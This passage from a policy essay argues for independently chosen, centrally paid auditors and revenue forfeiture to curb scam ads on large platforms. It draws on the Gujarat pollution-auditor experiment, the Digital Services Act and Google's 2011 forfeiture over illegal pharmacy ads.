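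An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat avoids that problem. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported false readings just below the legal limit. In the experiment, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo and colleagues, 2013), researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. Those auditors became 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

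The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to be independently audited every year, but each platform hires and pays its own auditor. The European Commission nevertheless found that the risk from Meta's scam ads had stayed largely unchanged over several years. Audits might work better if a regulator chose the auditors, paid them from a levy on all platforms, and had someone else recheck a random sample of ads and enforcement decisions. Fraud is harder to measure than pollution, though, so auditors would sometimes disagree with the platform for good reasons.

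Forfeiture has a direct precedent in online advertising. In 2011 Google agreed to forfeit $500 million for letting Canadian pharmacies target Americans with prescription drug ads that led to illegal imports. The US Justice Department took more than Google's own gain, because the sum covered both Google's revenue from the ads and the pharmacies' revenue from American customers. Taking more than a company gained helps to offset the chance that it is never caught.

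Before it paid, but after learning of the investigation in 2009, Google began requiring online pharmacies to be certified and hired an outside company to look for advertisers who broke the rules. The threat of prosecution may have mattered as much as the money, so the case cannot show what forfeiture alone would achieve. The case also depended on investigators who could identify the illegal ads. If a platform had to give up revenue only from accounts it had itself classed as fraudulent, it could keep more of the money by classing fewer accounts that way.
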